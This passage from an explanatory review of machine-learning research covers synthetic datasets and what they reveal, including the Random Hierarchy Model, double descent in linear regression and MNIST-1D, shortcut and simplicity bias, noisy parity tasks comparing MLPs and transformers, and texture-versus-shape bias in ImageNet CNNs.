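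The control doesn't show which departure from a Gaussian distribution matters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived an equation for the early training of a single unit and found that, for data of this kind, the effect depends on the distribution of values at individual pixels. It is strongest when every pixel is either −1 or 1. Their analysis also predicts that some clearly non-Gaussian data, such as Gaussian images each multiplied by a random contrast factor, should produce no localised filters. Simulations with many units agreed with the analysis, so "non-Gaussian" was too broad a description of the cause.

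Non-Gaussian statistics can't be enough in general either, because photographs have them too. The artificial task or the unlimited supply of fresh examples probably also helps.

### Depth and the reach of a filter

More layers let a CNN combine points that are farther apart. If each filter is two points wide and each layer halves the length of the signal, the span of input that one unit covers doubles with every layer, so twelve layers can connect the two ends of a 4,096-point signal. Without the halving, each layer adds only one point to the span, and connecting the ends takes 4,095 layers.

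Wang and Wu proved that a deep CNN that halves the input's length at each layer needs only about log² d examples to learn a label that depends on a few of the input's d points, even if those points are at opposite ends. They also trained a six-layer CNN with wider filters on 400 examples of 4,096 points each. It learned both short-range and long-range rules of this type, while a two-layer fully connected network and linear regression overfitted. A deep CNN can therefore learn long-range patterns even though each layer combines only nearby points.

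Depth probably has benefits besides reach, but they are hard to isolate using photographs. In Neyshabur's experiments, a CNN with a single convolutional layer scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10 after 400 passes through the training data and 87.1% after 4,000, close to the deep network's 89.8%. Without weight sharing, the deep and shallow versions finished with almost the same accuracy.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

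A popular explanation for the success of deep networks is that real data are built in levels and each layer learns one level. In images, for example, edges form eyes, and eyes and mouths form faces. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a data generator, to test whether such data require depth.

The generator works like a grammar. It starts with a class label and replaces it with a short string of symbols, then replaces each of those symbols with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m possible replacements, all of length s, so the final input has s^L symbols. The generator picks the replacement rules at random once and keeps them fixed. No string can come from two symbols, so each input has only one possible label.

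Here is a small instance with two classes, two levels, and two replacements per symbol.

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| Class A | p q, or q r |
| Class B | q p, or r q |
| p | 1 2, or 3 1 |
| q | 1 1, or 2 3 |
| r | 2 2, or 3 3 |

To make an example of class A, the generator might choose q r, then replace q with 2 3 and r with 2 2. The network receives 2 3 2 2 and the label A, but never the intermediate symbols q and r. Replacing 2 3 with 1 1 gives 1 1 2 2, which also belongs to class A because 2 3 and 1 1 both stand for q. Cagnetta and colleagues call such pairs synonyms.

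A learner can discover the synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each class. Inputs that begin with 1 2 or 3 1 are always in class A, those that begin with 2 2 or 3 3 are always in class B, and those that begin with 1 1 or 2 3 are equally often in either. Pairs with the same statistics are synonyms, so the learner can replace each group with a single symbol. This halves the length of the input, and the same procedure works on the next level.

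In larger instances the differences between groups are small, and the learner needs enough examples to detect them. The following rough calculation uses n classes and v symbols per level.

Within a class, L successive choices among m rules give m^L routes to a given place in the input. These routes lead to mv different strings, so each string gets about m^L/(mv) of them. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies, by a relative amount of about √(mv/m^L). This variation is the signal. In a training set of P examples, about P/(nmv) have a particular class and a particular string at that place, so the counts have relative sampling noise of about √(nmv/P). The signal is larger than the noise once P exceeds

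n × m^L.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep CNNs on many versions of the task and recorded how many examples they needed to bring the error below a tenth of that from guessing. The number closely followed the same formula, n × m^L. With eight classes (n = 8), three levels (L = 3), m = v = 8 and strings of length two, the formula gives 4,096 examples, out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. Two-layer fully connected networks needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length.

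Deep MLPs gave results similar to those of deep CNNs, so depth mattered here rather than convolution. Depth alone wasn't enough, because deep networks failed when trained in a regime where the layers don't learn new features.

As a negative control, the researchers also chose rules that made every string equally common in every class, at every level, so string frequencies gave no information about the class. A deep CNN whose layers matched the hierarchy then performed close to chance, in most cases even when trained on over 90% of all possible inputs. A hierarchy alone therefore doesn't make a task learnable. Small pieces of the input must also correlate with the label, as they do under the random rules of the standard version.

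In 2023 the formula for deep networks was supported by experiments, an approximate calculation, and a proof for one training step of a much simpler network. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that a deep CNN can learn the task from about m^L examples. They train the CNN one layer at a time, using filters of the same length as the strings in the grammar, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary training. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture supported by experiments.

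The threshold may depend more on the data than on the training method. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) describes work in which CLAPP, a network trained without sending errors backwards through its layers, also needed about m^L examples.

### CNNs and transformers on the same grammar

In the 2023 analysis, sharing weights did not reduce the number of examples needed to find synonyms in one training step. It did help in a different task, predicting the last symbol of a string from the others. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) calculated how many examples a network needs to discover ℓ levels of hidden symbols. Up to a shared factor, a transformer needs m^(2ℓ+1) examples and a CNN needs m^(ℓ+2). With m = 4 and three levels, the transformer needs 16 times as many examples as the CNN.

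The difference arises because symbols near the end of the string correlate strongly with the last symbol, and distant ones only weakly. A CNN can learn a rule where the correlation is strong and apply it everywhere, whereas a transformer, on this account, has to detect the weaker correlations too. In classification, every part of the input is equally far from the label, so no part has a stronger correlation from which the CNN could learn the rule first.

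These predictions were calculated by assuming that networks learn from correlations in this way, so they could have been wrong, but the measured learning curves agreed with them. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained a transformer with the CNN's optimiser, it learned later but its curve kept the same shape. An LCN kept up with the CNN for the first two drops in error, then slowed down and followed a curve with the same shape as the transformer's. This suggests that the CNN's later advantage comes from weight sharing rather than small windows.

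The CNN had one layer for each level of the grammar, and its filters were exactly as long as the grammar's strings. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that this match gave the CNN its advantage and suggest that less regular trees might favour transformers, so the experiment doesn't show that CNNs are better at language.

Later generators relax these restrictions one at a time. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made some rules much more common than others, as some words are in real language. In classification, the error falls as a power of the number of examples, at a rate that depends on how unequal the rules are. In next-symbol prediction, the inequality affects only the details of the learning curve. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) uses a related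 grammar that can be adjusted gradually from all rules being equally likely to one rule per symbol.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses a grammar in which a symbol can become either two or three lower-level symbols, so the tree is no longer regular. The boundaries between groups fall in different places in different strings, and a CNN with fixed, non-overlapping windows no longer lines up with them.

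## What does double descent on a synthetic dataset show?

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The peak usually lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit its whole training set. The same pattern can appear as a network trains for longer or gets more data. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named it in 2019. Statisticians had long expected a U-shaped curve, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise in the sample. The second fall was surprising because it happens in models that fit every training example, including mislabelled ones.

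Beyond the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Test error then depends on which one the training procedure finds, so the second fall in test error partly reflects inductive bias.

MNIST-1D reproduces double descent on an ordinary computer. How much this proves depends on how easily synthetic data produce the curve, which a short calculation can show for linear regression.

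### Forty examples and a growing list of features

Suppose each of n training examples has d features, all drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance 1, and the model estimates the d weights. If d is smaller than n, no set of weights fits every noisy label, and least squares gives the set with the smallest total squared error. If d is larger than n, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and researchers usually take the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient descent reaches this solution without an added penalty on large weights, provided all the weights start at zero.

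Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, split the average squared error on new inputs, beyond the noise that no model could predict, into a variance and a bias. The variance comes from the noise in the training labels. In this set-up it is the average of

1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …,

where the σ's are the non-zero singular values of the training data, which measure how much the examples vary in each direction they cover. A standard result about Gaussian matrices turns this average into

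d/(n − d − 1) for d below n − 1, and n/(d − n − 1) for d above n + 1.

Between those limits the average is infinite.

The bias comes from directions that the training examples do not cover. There are none when d is at most n. When there are more features than examples, the examples cover only n of the d directions, and the minimum-norm solution puts no weight on the rest. If the squared true weights sum to B, the resulting bias averages (1 − n/d)B. For n = 40 and B = 1, the values are as follows.

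| Features d | Variance | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 38 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| 42 | 40 | 0.05 | 40.05 |
| 80 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 1.53 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

The error falls sharply in the second descent, but the 400-feature model is still slightly worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of exactly 1. The best models here are small, and with 5 features the error is only 0.15. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better.

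The same formulas show how extra data can increase the error. With 42 features and 20 examples, the total error is about 1.5. Doubling the examples to 40 brings the model to its threshold and raises the error to 40. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports that deep networks can also do worse when trained on more data.

A case with only two examples shows where the peak comes from. Their features are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the true label is the first feature, so both labels should be 1. Noise raises the second label to 1.1. The only weights that fit both labels are 1 and 1. The second weight should be 0, so an error of 0.1 in a label has caused an error of 1 in a weight. This happens because the two examples barely differ in the second feature, so fitting the different labels takes a large weight on that feature.

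If we add an irrelevant third feature, with the value 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, the minimum-norm weights become roughly 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05. They still fit both labels exactly. The examples now differ by 2 in the third feature, so small weights are enough to produce the extra 0.1, and the error in the second weight drops from 1 to 0.05.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain that label noise does the most damage when, in the same direction, the training examples vary only slightly, the test input varies a lot, and the labels contain something the best possible model cannot explain. The first condition is most likely to hold near the threshold, where the smallest non-zero singular value tends to be at its lowest. The researchers removed each condition in turn by deleting the small singular values, confining the test inputs to directions in which the training data varied substantially,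 and replacing the labels with a linear model's predictions. Each change eliminated the peak, both on artificial teacher-student data and on three real datasets covering Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy, so for linear regression the mechanism is the same in real and synthetic data.

The second descent also depends on starting the weights at zero. Gradient descent never changes the weights in directions that the training examples do not cover. If every weight starts as a standard Gaussian draw, the random components in those directions remain after training and add about d − n to the error, much as the untrained weights spoiled the MLP's answers in the bump example. The total error then falls from 42 at 42 features to about 14 at 47 and rises to 361 at 400, even though the model fits the same 40 examples perfectly throughout.

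### Placing the peaks

The regression above has no first descent, because even the smallest model includes every feature that affects the label. To get the full curve, the designer has to leave some of these features out of the small models. Suppose 20 features affect the label, with B = 10, and the model receives these first and irrelevant features afterwards. A model with 5 features then misses three quarters of the signal, which acts as extra noise. The table below gives the total error for this generator and two variations, all with 40 training examples and equally weighted useful features.

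| Features d | 5 | 10 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 80 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 useful, noise variance 1 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 38 | 40.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 20 useful, no noise | 8.6 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 60 useful, no noise | 10.5 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 143 | 123 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

With the first generator, test error falls, rises and falls again, then slowly rises as bias dominates. Without noise, the peak at the threshold disappears. It returns with 60 useful features, even though the labels are still noiseless, because a model with about 40 features misses a third of the signal. All three rows use the same model and training method.

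Chen and colleagues proved that a designer has far more control than this. They add features one at a time and ask whether the error rises or falls. As long as there are fewer features than examples, an extra feature never lowers the error, whatever the distribution of the data. (They assume, as in the first table, that the small models miss nothing useful.) Once there are at least n + 8 features, the designer can produce any sequence of rises and falls by choosing the distribution of the data. The designer forces a fall by drawing the new feature from a Gaussian with a suitable variance, and a rise by drawing it from a mixture with three equal peaks, at −μ, 0 and μ, again with suitable settings.

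The designer can make the rise as large as they like by moving the outer peaks of the new feature's distribution further away. All the training values of that feature may fall in the middle peak while a test value falls in an outer one, and the model then applies its weight to a number far outside anything in training. For 40 examples, the chance of this is less than one in a billion billion. The theorem is about the average over all possible training sets, which includes this event, but a simulation would almost certainly miss a rise that depended on it, though smaller rises can occur without it.

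The theorem allows the curve to be shaped freely beyond the threshold, but only under a condition on the signal. One version sets all the true weights to zero, so the labels are pure noise. The other draws the true weights from a Gaussian distribution that must be narrow enough relative to the noise. Chen and colleagues also remark that complicated curves are rare in practice outside carefully built examples. They conclude that realistic curves come from a poorly understood interaction between typical data and the inductive biases of learning algorithms.

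Changing the order in which a model gains parameters can also move a peak, even when the data stay fixed. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) showed this in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, where they revisited the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not involve neural networks, mainly using 10,000 images from MNIST.

One of these experiments used decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves using a series of questions. Belkin and colleagues grew a single tree until it could add no more leaves, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Test error peaked exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two quantities separately and found no double descent in either. Adding trees only lowered test error, and adding leaves gave an ordinary curve with at most one fall and one rise. By switching earlier, Curth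 and colleagues could move or remove the peak.

Curth and colleagues found that linear regression also switches between two ways of gaining parameters, although it seems to have only one. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm solution gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, chosen without looking at the labels. Extra features improve these combinations, but the model still fits only n weights to the labels. The researchers then varied the number of combinations and the number of extra features separately. This produced curves with several peaks. It also produced some second descents in models that never fitted their training data exactly, which shows that a second descent doesn't require interpolation.

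Curth and colleagues also propose a different way of counting parameters, based on how strongly each prediction depends on individual training labels. By this count, a method that averages the labels of the k nearest of n training examples has n/k effective parameters. When they plotted test error against this count, the double descent curves for trees, boosting (which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and regression became U-shaped.

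For the 40-example regression, this effective parameter count is on average n times the variance term, or 1,600 at 42 features and only 4.5 at 400. This sensibly corrects the idea that the 400-feature model is more complex. But the curve folds partly by construction, because the new horizontal axis includes the quantity that causes the peak. Curth and colleagues also leave open whether a similar explanation holds for deep networks.

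### The MNIST-1D result

Greydanus trained fully connected and convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST-1D and found double descent in both. The 2020 paper also reports that the threshold depended on the training objective, which Greydanus had not seen in earlier work. The threshold was at nK parameters with squared error, where K is the number of outputs, and at n parameters with log loss, which rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability.

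For the default training set of 4,000 signals and ten digits, the thresholds would be 40,000 parameters for squared error and 4,000 for log loss. An MLP with one hidden layer reaches them at about 780 and 78 hidden units. The difference is plausible because reaching zero squared error requires every output to match a particular number for every example. That gives nK equations, and a model generally needs about as many parameters as equations. With log loss, a network that gives the right class the highest output for every example can usually push the loss towards zero by scaling up its outputs.

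Belkin and colleagues had already shown the squared-error half of the claim. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 real MNIST images and found the threshold at nK parameters, or about 50 hidden units. MNIST-1D reproduced this result, so only its finding about log loss is potentially new.

That finding has had little follow-up. The abstract of the 2024 version by Greydanus and Kobak still lists double descent among the dataset's uses but does not mention the two thresholds. Other experiments suggest that the threshold's location depends on more than the number of examples and outputs. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post about the experiments that OpenAI summarised, reports that changing the optimisation algorithm could move the threshold, and that the peak moved with it. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a study of networks learning modular arithmetic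 from data with some wrong answers, found that stronger weight decay moves the threshold to larger models.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the threshold of n in the MNIST-1D experiment carries over to other networks, labels and training settings. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear classifier with d weights can usually separate two randomly labelled classes if there are fewer than about 2d examples, so with n examples its threshold is near n/2 parameters. It needs fewer still if the labels follow a pattern it can use. The threshold under log loss therefore depends on the labels as well as on their number, whereas in least-squares regression with independent features it does not depend on the labels.

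### Label noise as a setting

In most double descent experiments on deep networks, researchers deliberately mislabel some of the training data. The best-known curve in *Deep Double Descent* comes from ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. In earlier experiments summarised in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), the peak grew with the share of wrong labels.

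Regression suggests why, since the whole variance term is proportional to the noise variance and vanishes when there is no noise, as Werner (2026) notes in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*. But missing features have the same effect as random noise in the third row of the table above, and Schaeffer and colleagues likewise stress that a perfectly regular pattern can cause the peak if the model cannot represent it.

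Several studies have tested deep networks without label noise. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 20% and 60% of the labels wrong. At 0%, they found no double descent in the test error over the course of training.

They also estimated what share of the units in the last convolutional layer responded to shapes. At 20% noise, this share followed the test error through its first fall and rise, with a correlation of 0.78. At 60% noise, the correlation was −0.56. Without noise, the share still went down, up and down again, although the test error did not. Changes inside the network that accompany double descent at one noise level can therefore occur without it at another, so they are doubtful as an explanation for it.

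In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) also found that double descent during training disappeared when they removed the label noise. They compared the network with a new linear classifier trained on its last hidden layer. With noisy labels, the new classifier predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network did, so the hidden layers contained useful information that the network's own final layer was not using well. This gap also disappeared without label noise. They add that clean, extreme forms of double descent do not typically arise in ordinary training, and that researchers induce them with unusual recipes.

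*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that double descent during training appears only when noise exceeds a critical level, both in a model simple enough to solve exactly and in experiments.

Even heavy label noise does not guarantee double descent. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three MLPs of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 passes through the data. It then memorised the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000, then fell again. The middle-sized network's test loss never rose, while the smallest network's rose and did not recover, even after a million passes.

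By the end of training, all three networks fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, so fitting the noise cannot be the cause of the second descent. The smallest network has about 3.7 million weights for 50,000 images, more than seven times nK and more than seventy times n, yet Kubo and colleagues group its behaviour with that of small models.

More noise can also change the end of the curve. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found that when the noise is large enough relative to the number of examples, test loss rises again in the widest networks, so a network of intermediate width does best. The regression table also ends with a rise, but that rise comes from the signal lost in uncovered directions, which happens with or without noise.

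Artificial noise can make the second descent look better than it is. Werner simulated regression with 50 training examples and 20 useful features, then added 100 to some of the training labels. With enough features, the minimum-norm solution did better on clean test data than several methods designed to resist such errors. But for the version with independent features, if five labels are corrupted and the true weights are standard Gaussian draws, the formulas above give an expected error of about 37 at 3,000 features, compared with 20 for always predicting zero. A simulation like this should include that simple baseline as well as the competing methods.

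### What follows from reproducing the curve

The MNIST-1D experiment shows that double descent in neural networks does not require photographs or a large computer. This makes the dataset useful for studying how the peak in test error changes with the network or the training method.

The double descent curve is weak evidence that MNIST-1D resembles real images. Gaussian features with no spatial structure produce it too, so a dataset could capture nothing about images and still produce the curve. The curve also gives little support to any particular explanation of double descent, because label noise, missing features and a switch between two ways of adding parameters can each produce it. If a designer raises the label noise until a peak appears, the peak mainly confirms that the noise was high enough.

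Linear regression is a poor guide to the details of double descent in deep networks. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the peak as rigorously understood in solvable models such as linear regression, but more complicated in nonlinear deep networks. One reason, given in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is that the regression formula leaves out how deep networks learn their own features. Experiments on small networks can help if they measure something that neither the formula nor the generator already determines.

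The claim about log loss is a good candidate, and MNIST-1D is well suited to testing it. A researcher could drop five of the ten digits, give the network five outputs and keep the training set at 4,000 signals. If Greydanus's rule is right, the threshold should fall from 40,000 to 20,000 parameters under squared error but stay at 4,000 under log loss. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of label noise and weight decay would test whether the rule holds beyond the original settings.

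## How do researchers test which of several features a network prefers?

To find out which feature a network relies on, researchers test it on inputs where the features point to different answers. If the network's answers follow one feature, researchers say it prefers that feature.

Researchers can generate data containing chosen features and train a network on it, or they can take a network already trained on photographs and show it pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Either way, they have to decide how large, strong and complicated each feature is, and those decisions can determine which feature the network prefers.

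### Reliable features and easy ones

A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* introduced the term "availability" because predictivity alone did not explain which features networks used. If a network favors an available feature over a more predictive one, researchers call the first a shortcut and the second the core feature.

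Two studies from 2020 had already used datasets with features of unequal difficulty. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature based on XOR, which for two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so neither bit is informative without the other. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the hard one inside the network even though the easy one was less predictive.

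They also drew 100,000 pictures covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours (a factorial design). When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network's upper layers held far more information about colour than about shape. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, those layers held more information about shape. The ranking of colour, then shape, then texture matched how easily a linear classifier could read each feature from an untrained network, so the preference was partly there before training.

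In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Others had used this bias to explain why networks generalise well, usually without saying what "simple" meant. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. One cut is enough if the feature is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, but it takes two if the feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other.

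One dataset had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature needed a single cut to separate the classes, and the other 49 needed four. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. The network still used only the simple feature when the researchers corrupted it in a tenth of the examples, which limited any rule based on that feature alone to 95% accuracy. They found the same pattern with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, where networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

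Shah and colleagues designed these datasets partly to capture a weakness already known from real data, that small changes to an input can cause a network to make errors. The fragility of networks trained on them was therefore expected. Capturing that weakness did not require a network to ignore 49 useful features, so the finding that networks ignored them completely is more informative.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

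The generator in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* controls how well each feature predicts the label and how easily a network can recover it. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. The generator draws each number from a bell curve centred at μ for examples labelled +1 and at −μ for those labelled −1. The number's sign agrees with the label 85% of the time if μ is 1.04, and 90% if μ is 1.28. The generator multiplies each number by an amplification factor and a random vector in 100 dimensions, then adds the two results to make the input. Amplification makes a feature larger without making it more predictive. The generator can also pass a feature through layers of a random network, which makes it harder to recover.

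Within each class the two numbers are correlated, so even the best possible classifier relies partly on the shortcut. With a correlation of 0.6 and predictivities of 85% and 90%, it weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut. The researchers therefore measure shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's.

When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks preferred it even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks preferred it more strongly. The researchers compared depths at an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 85%, which they chose because an earlier run had shown a bias at that setting. The comparison is good evidence that depth strengthens an existing bias, but it doesn't show how often depth would matter at milder settings.

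Linear networks showed much less bias in the experiments, and the researchers support this with a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer. They define sensitivity to a feature as how much slightly rescaling that feature changes the network's prediction function. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. They are therefore more sensitive to a feature with amplification 2 and μ = 1 than to one with amplification 1 and μ = 1.5, although the first is less predictive. For linear networks, the theorem gives no difference in sensitivity.

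The theorem gives little support to the claim that linear networks are less biased, so that claim rests on the experiments. In the approximation the theorem uses, a linear network can learn only one function, up to a constant multiple. Rescaling a feature changes only the multiple, which the measure ignores, so the measure must be zero. Yet the function weights each hidden number by the square of its amplification, so it heavily favours the amplified feature.

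In another test, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and each colour's availability was the size of its shape in pixels. ResNet-18 preferred the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. The researchers also tried Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at identifying birds on mismatched backgrounds.

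If "available" just means "whatever networks pick up easily", then the finding that networks prefer available features is true by definition. The generator avoids this circularity by fixing amplification and size in advance. But a designer can still make a network prefer almost any feature by amplifying it enough. The useful measurement is how much amplification it takes to offset a given loss of predictivity, and how that amount differs between architectures.

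### Hidden parities

Paren used the noisy k-parity task to compare the exchange rate in MLPs and transformers. As a formula, the label of a string x with d bits is

y = (x·h + e) mod 2.

Here h has a 1 at each position in the hidden half, x·h is the number of positions where both x and h have a 1, and "mod 2" gives 1 if that number is odd. The noise term e is 1 when the noise flips the label. The feature's predictivity, α, is the share of labels that the noise doesn't flip, and d sets the feature's availability.

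With four bits there are six possible hidden strings. Suppose h is 1 0 1 0 and x is 1 1 1 0. They share two ones, so the label is 0, or 1 if the noise flips it. A network that has found only the first hidden position has learned nothing useful, because the label depends equally on the third. Guessing that h is 1 1 0 0 is no better, since that gives the right label for exactly half of the 16 possible inputs. Training usually works by small improvements, and very few are possible when the label is a parity.

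The networks needed thousands of examples, although 20 would normally contain enough information to identify the hidden string. For 16 bits there are 12,870 possible strings, and each noise-free example rules out about half of the wrong ones.

Paren first trained both models on a single noise-free parity for 10,000 steps of 256 examples each. The MLP reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 different training examples, and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also reached 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but did worse with more data. The table gives its accuracy on an 18-bit parity, where guessing would score 50%. In the last column, the number of steps grows with the training set, so the network trains on each example about 320 times.

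| Different training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | – | 100% |
| New examples at every step | 50% | 50% | – |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000, it saw each example only about 32 times in 10,000 steps and had not begun to fit them, but given ten times as many steps, it learned the rule perfectly. More data therefore slowed the transformer's learning without lowering the accuracy it could eventually reach, which is all Paren claims. Earlier work had found similar benefits from repeating examples on other tasks, so the new parts are the parity setting and the contrast with MLPs. Paren suggests that more varied data may make each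 training step noisier, but did not test this.

The two schedules are the same for 8,000 examples, so the gap between 76% and 71% roughly shows how much results vary between batches of runs.

Paren also argues that variety slows the transformer even when the steps are scaled. On a 22-bit parity, training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples and 77% with 240,000. This evidence is less convincing, because a network can reach high training accuracy on a small set by memorising it. Test accuracy rose from 60% with the smaller set to 70% with the larger one. Each figure averages at least five runs. If a run either finds the rule or stays at chance, the test accuracies would correspond to about one success in five and two in five.

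### What the comparison can support

When Paren lowered predictivity by adding noise to the labels, the transformer was less affected than the MLP, which often memorised the wrong labels. The transformer lost more accuracy than the MLP when longer parities lowered availability. Larger training sets widened both differences.

Results were similar on datasets with several features, though not in every case. In one dataset, five weak features each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and a strong feature always did. A majority vote of the weak features would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both models reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training set but failed to use the strong feature when it had 10 or more bits, unless the weak features had only two bits each. When new examples arrived at every step, the MLP improved, but the transformer often got worse. With only two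 features and at least 80,000 examples, however, both models always learned to use the better feature.

At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. Paren chose the sizes so that both models would show "interesting variation" over a similar range of parities, and argues that no way of matching two architectures is clearly fair. That is reasonable, but it means the experiments cannot rank the architectures. Both models managed 16-bit parities with 8,000 examples, but this tie depends on the sizes Paren chose. Choosing sizes this way also confines the study to the range where differences are easiest to see, so it can't show how common those differences are. The experiments can still show trends within each model, such as how its accuracy responds to more data or more noise.

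Size alone probably doesn't explain the contrast between those trends. The larger model had more room to memorise wrong labels and to represent long parities, yet it memorised fewer wrong labels and did worse on long parities. When Paren trained the smallest versions on new examples at every step, an MLP with 2,000 parameters learned 18-bit parities, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits.

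The difference in training recipes is a more serious problem. The transformer had weight decay and dropout, which both discourage memorisation, and the MLP had neither. Some of the transformer's resistance to noise may come from these two methods.

Paren's transformer also had a third of the MLP's learning rate (the size of each training step), which might have pushed it towards simple features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) that a higher learning rate can by itself move a network from shortcuts towards core features. One of their datasets, much like Paren's, used a long parity as the core feature and a short one as the shortcut. Paren repeated some experiments with the transformer at the MLP's rate, and its accuracy still rose and then fell as the training set grew, so the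 difference in learning rate probably doesn't explain the finding about data. The finding about noise needs a further test in which both models have the same weight decay and dropout.

### Cue conflict

Planted features show what a network learns from an artificial dataset. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

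They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, clock and bottle. All four CNNs in the study classified every one of these pictures correctly. The researchers then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of an object category with a texture category, which gives 1,280. In 80 of them, shape and texture came from the same category, so the analysis used the other 1,200. The score was

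shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. If a network gives the shape's category 200 times, the texture's 600 times and something else 400 times, its shape bias is 25%.

People scored 95.9%. The CNNs scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet mainly recognise textures, whereas people mainly recognise shapes.

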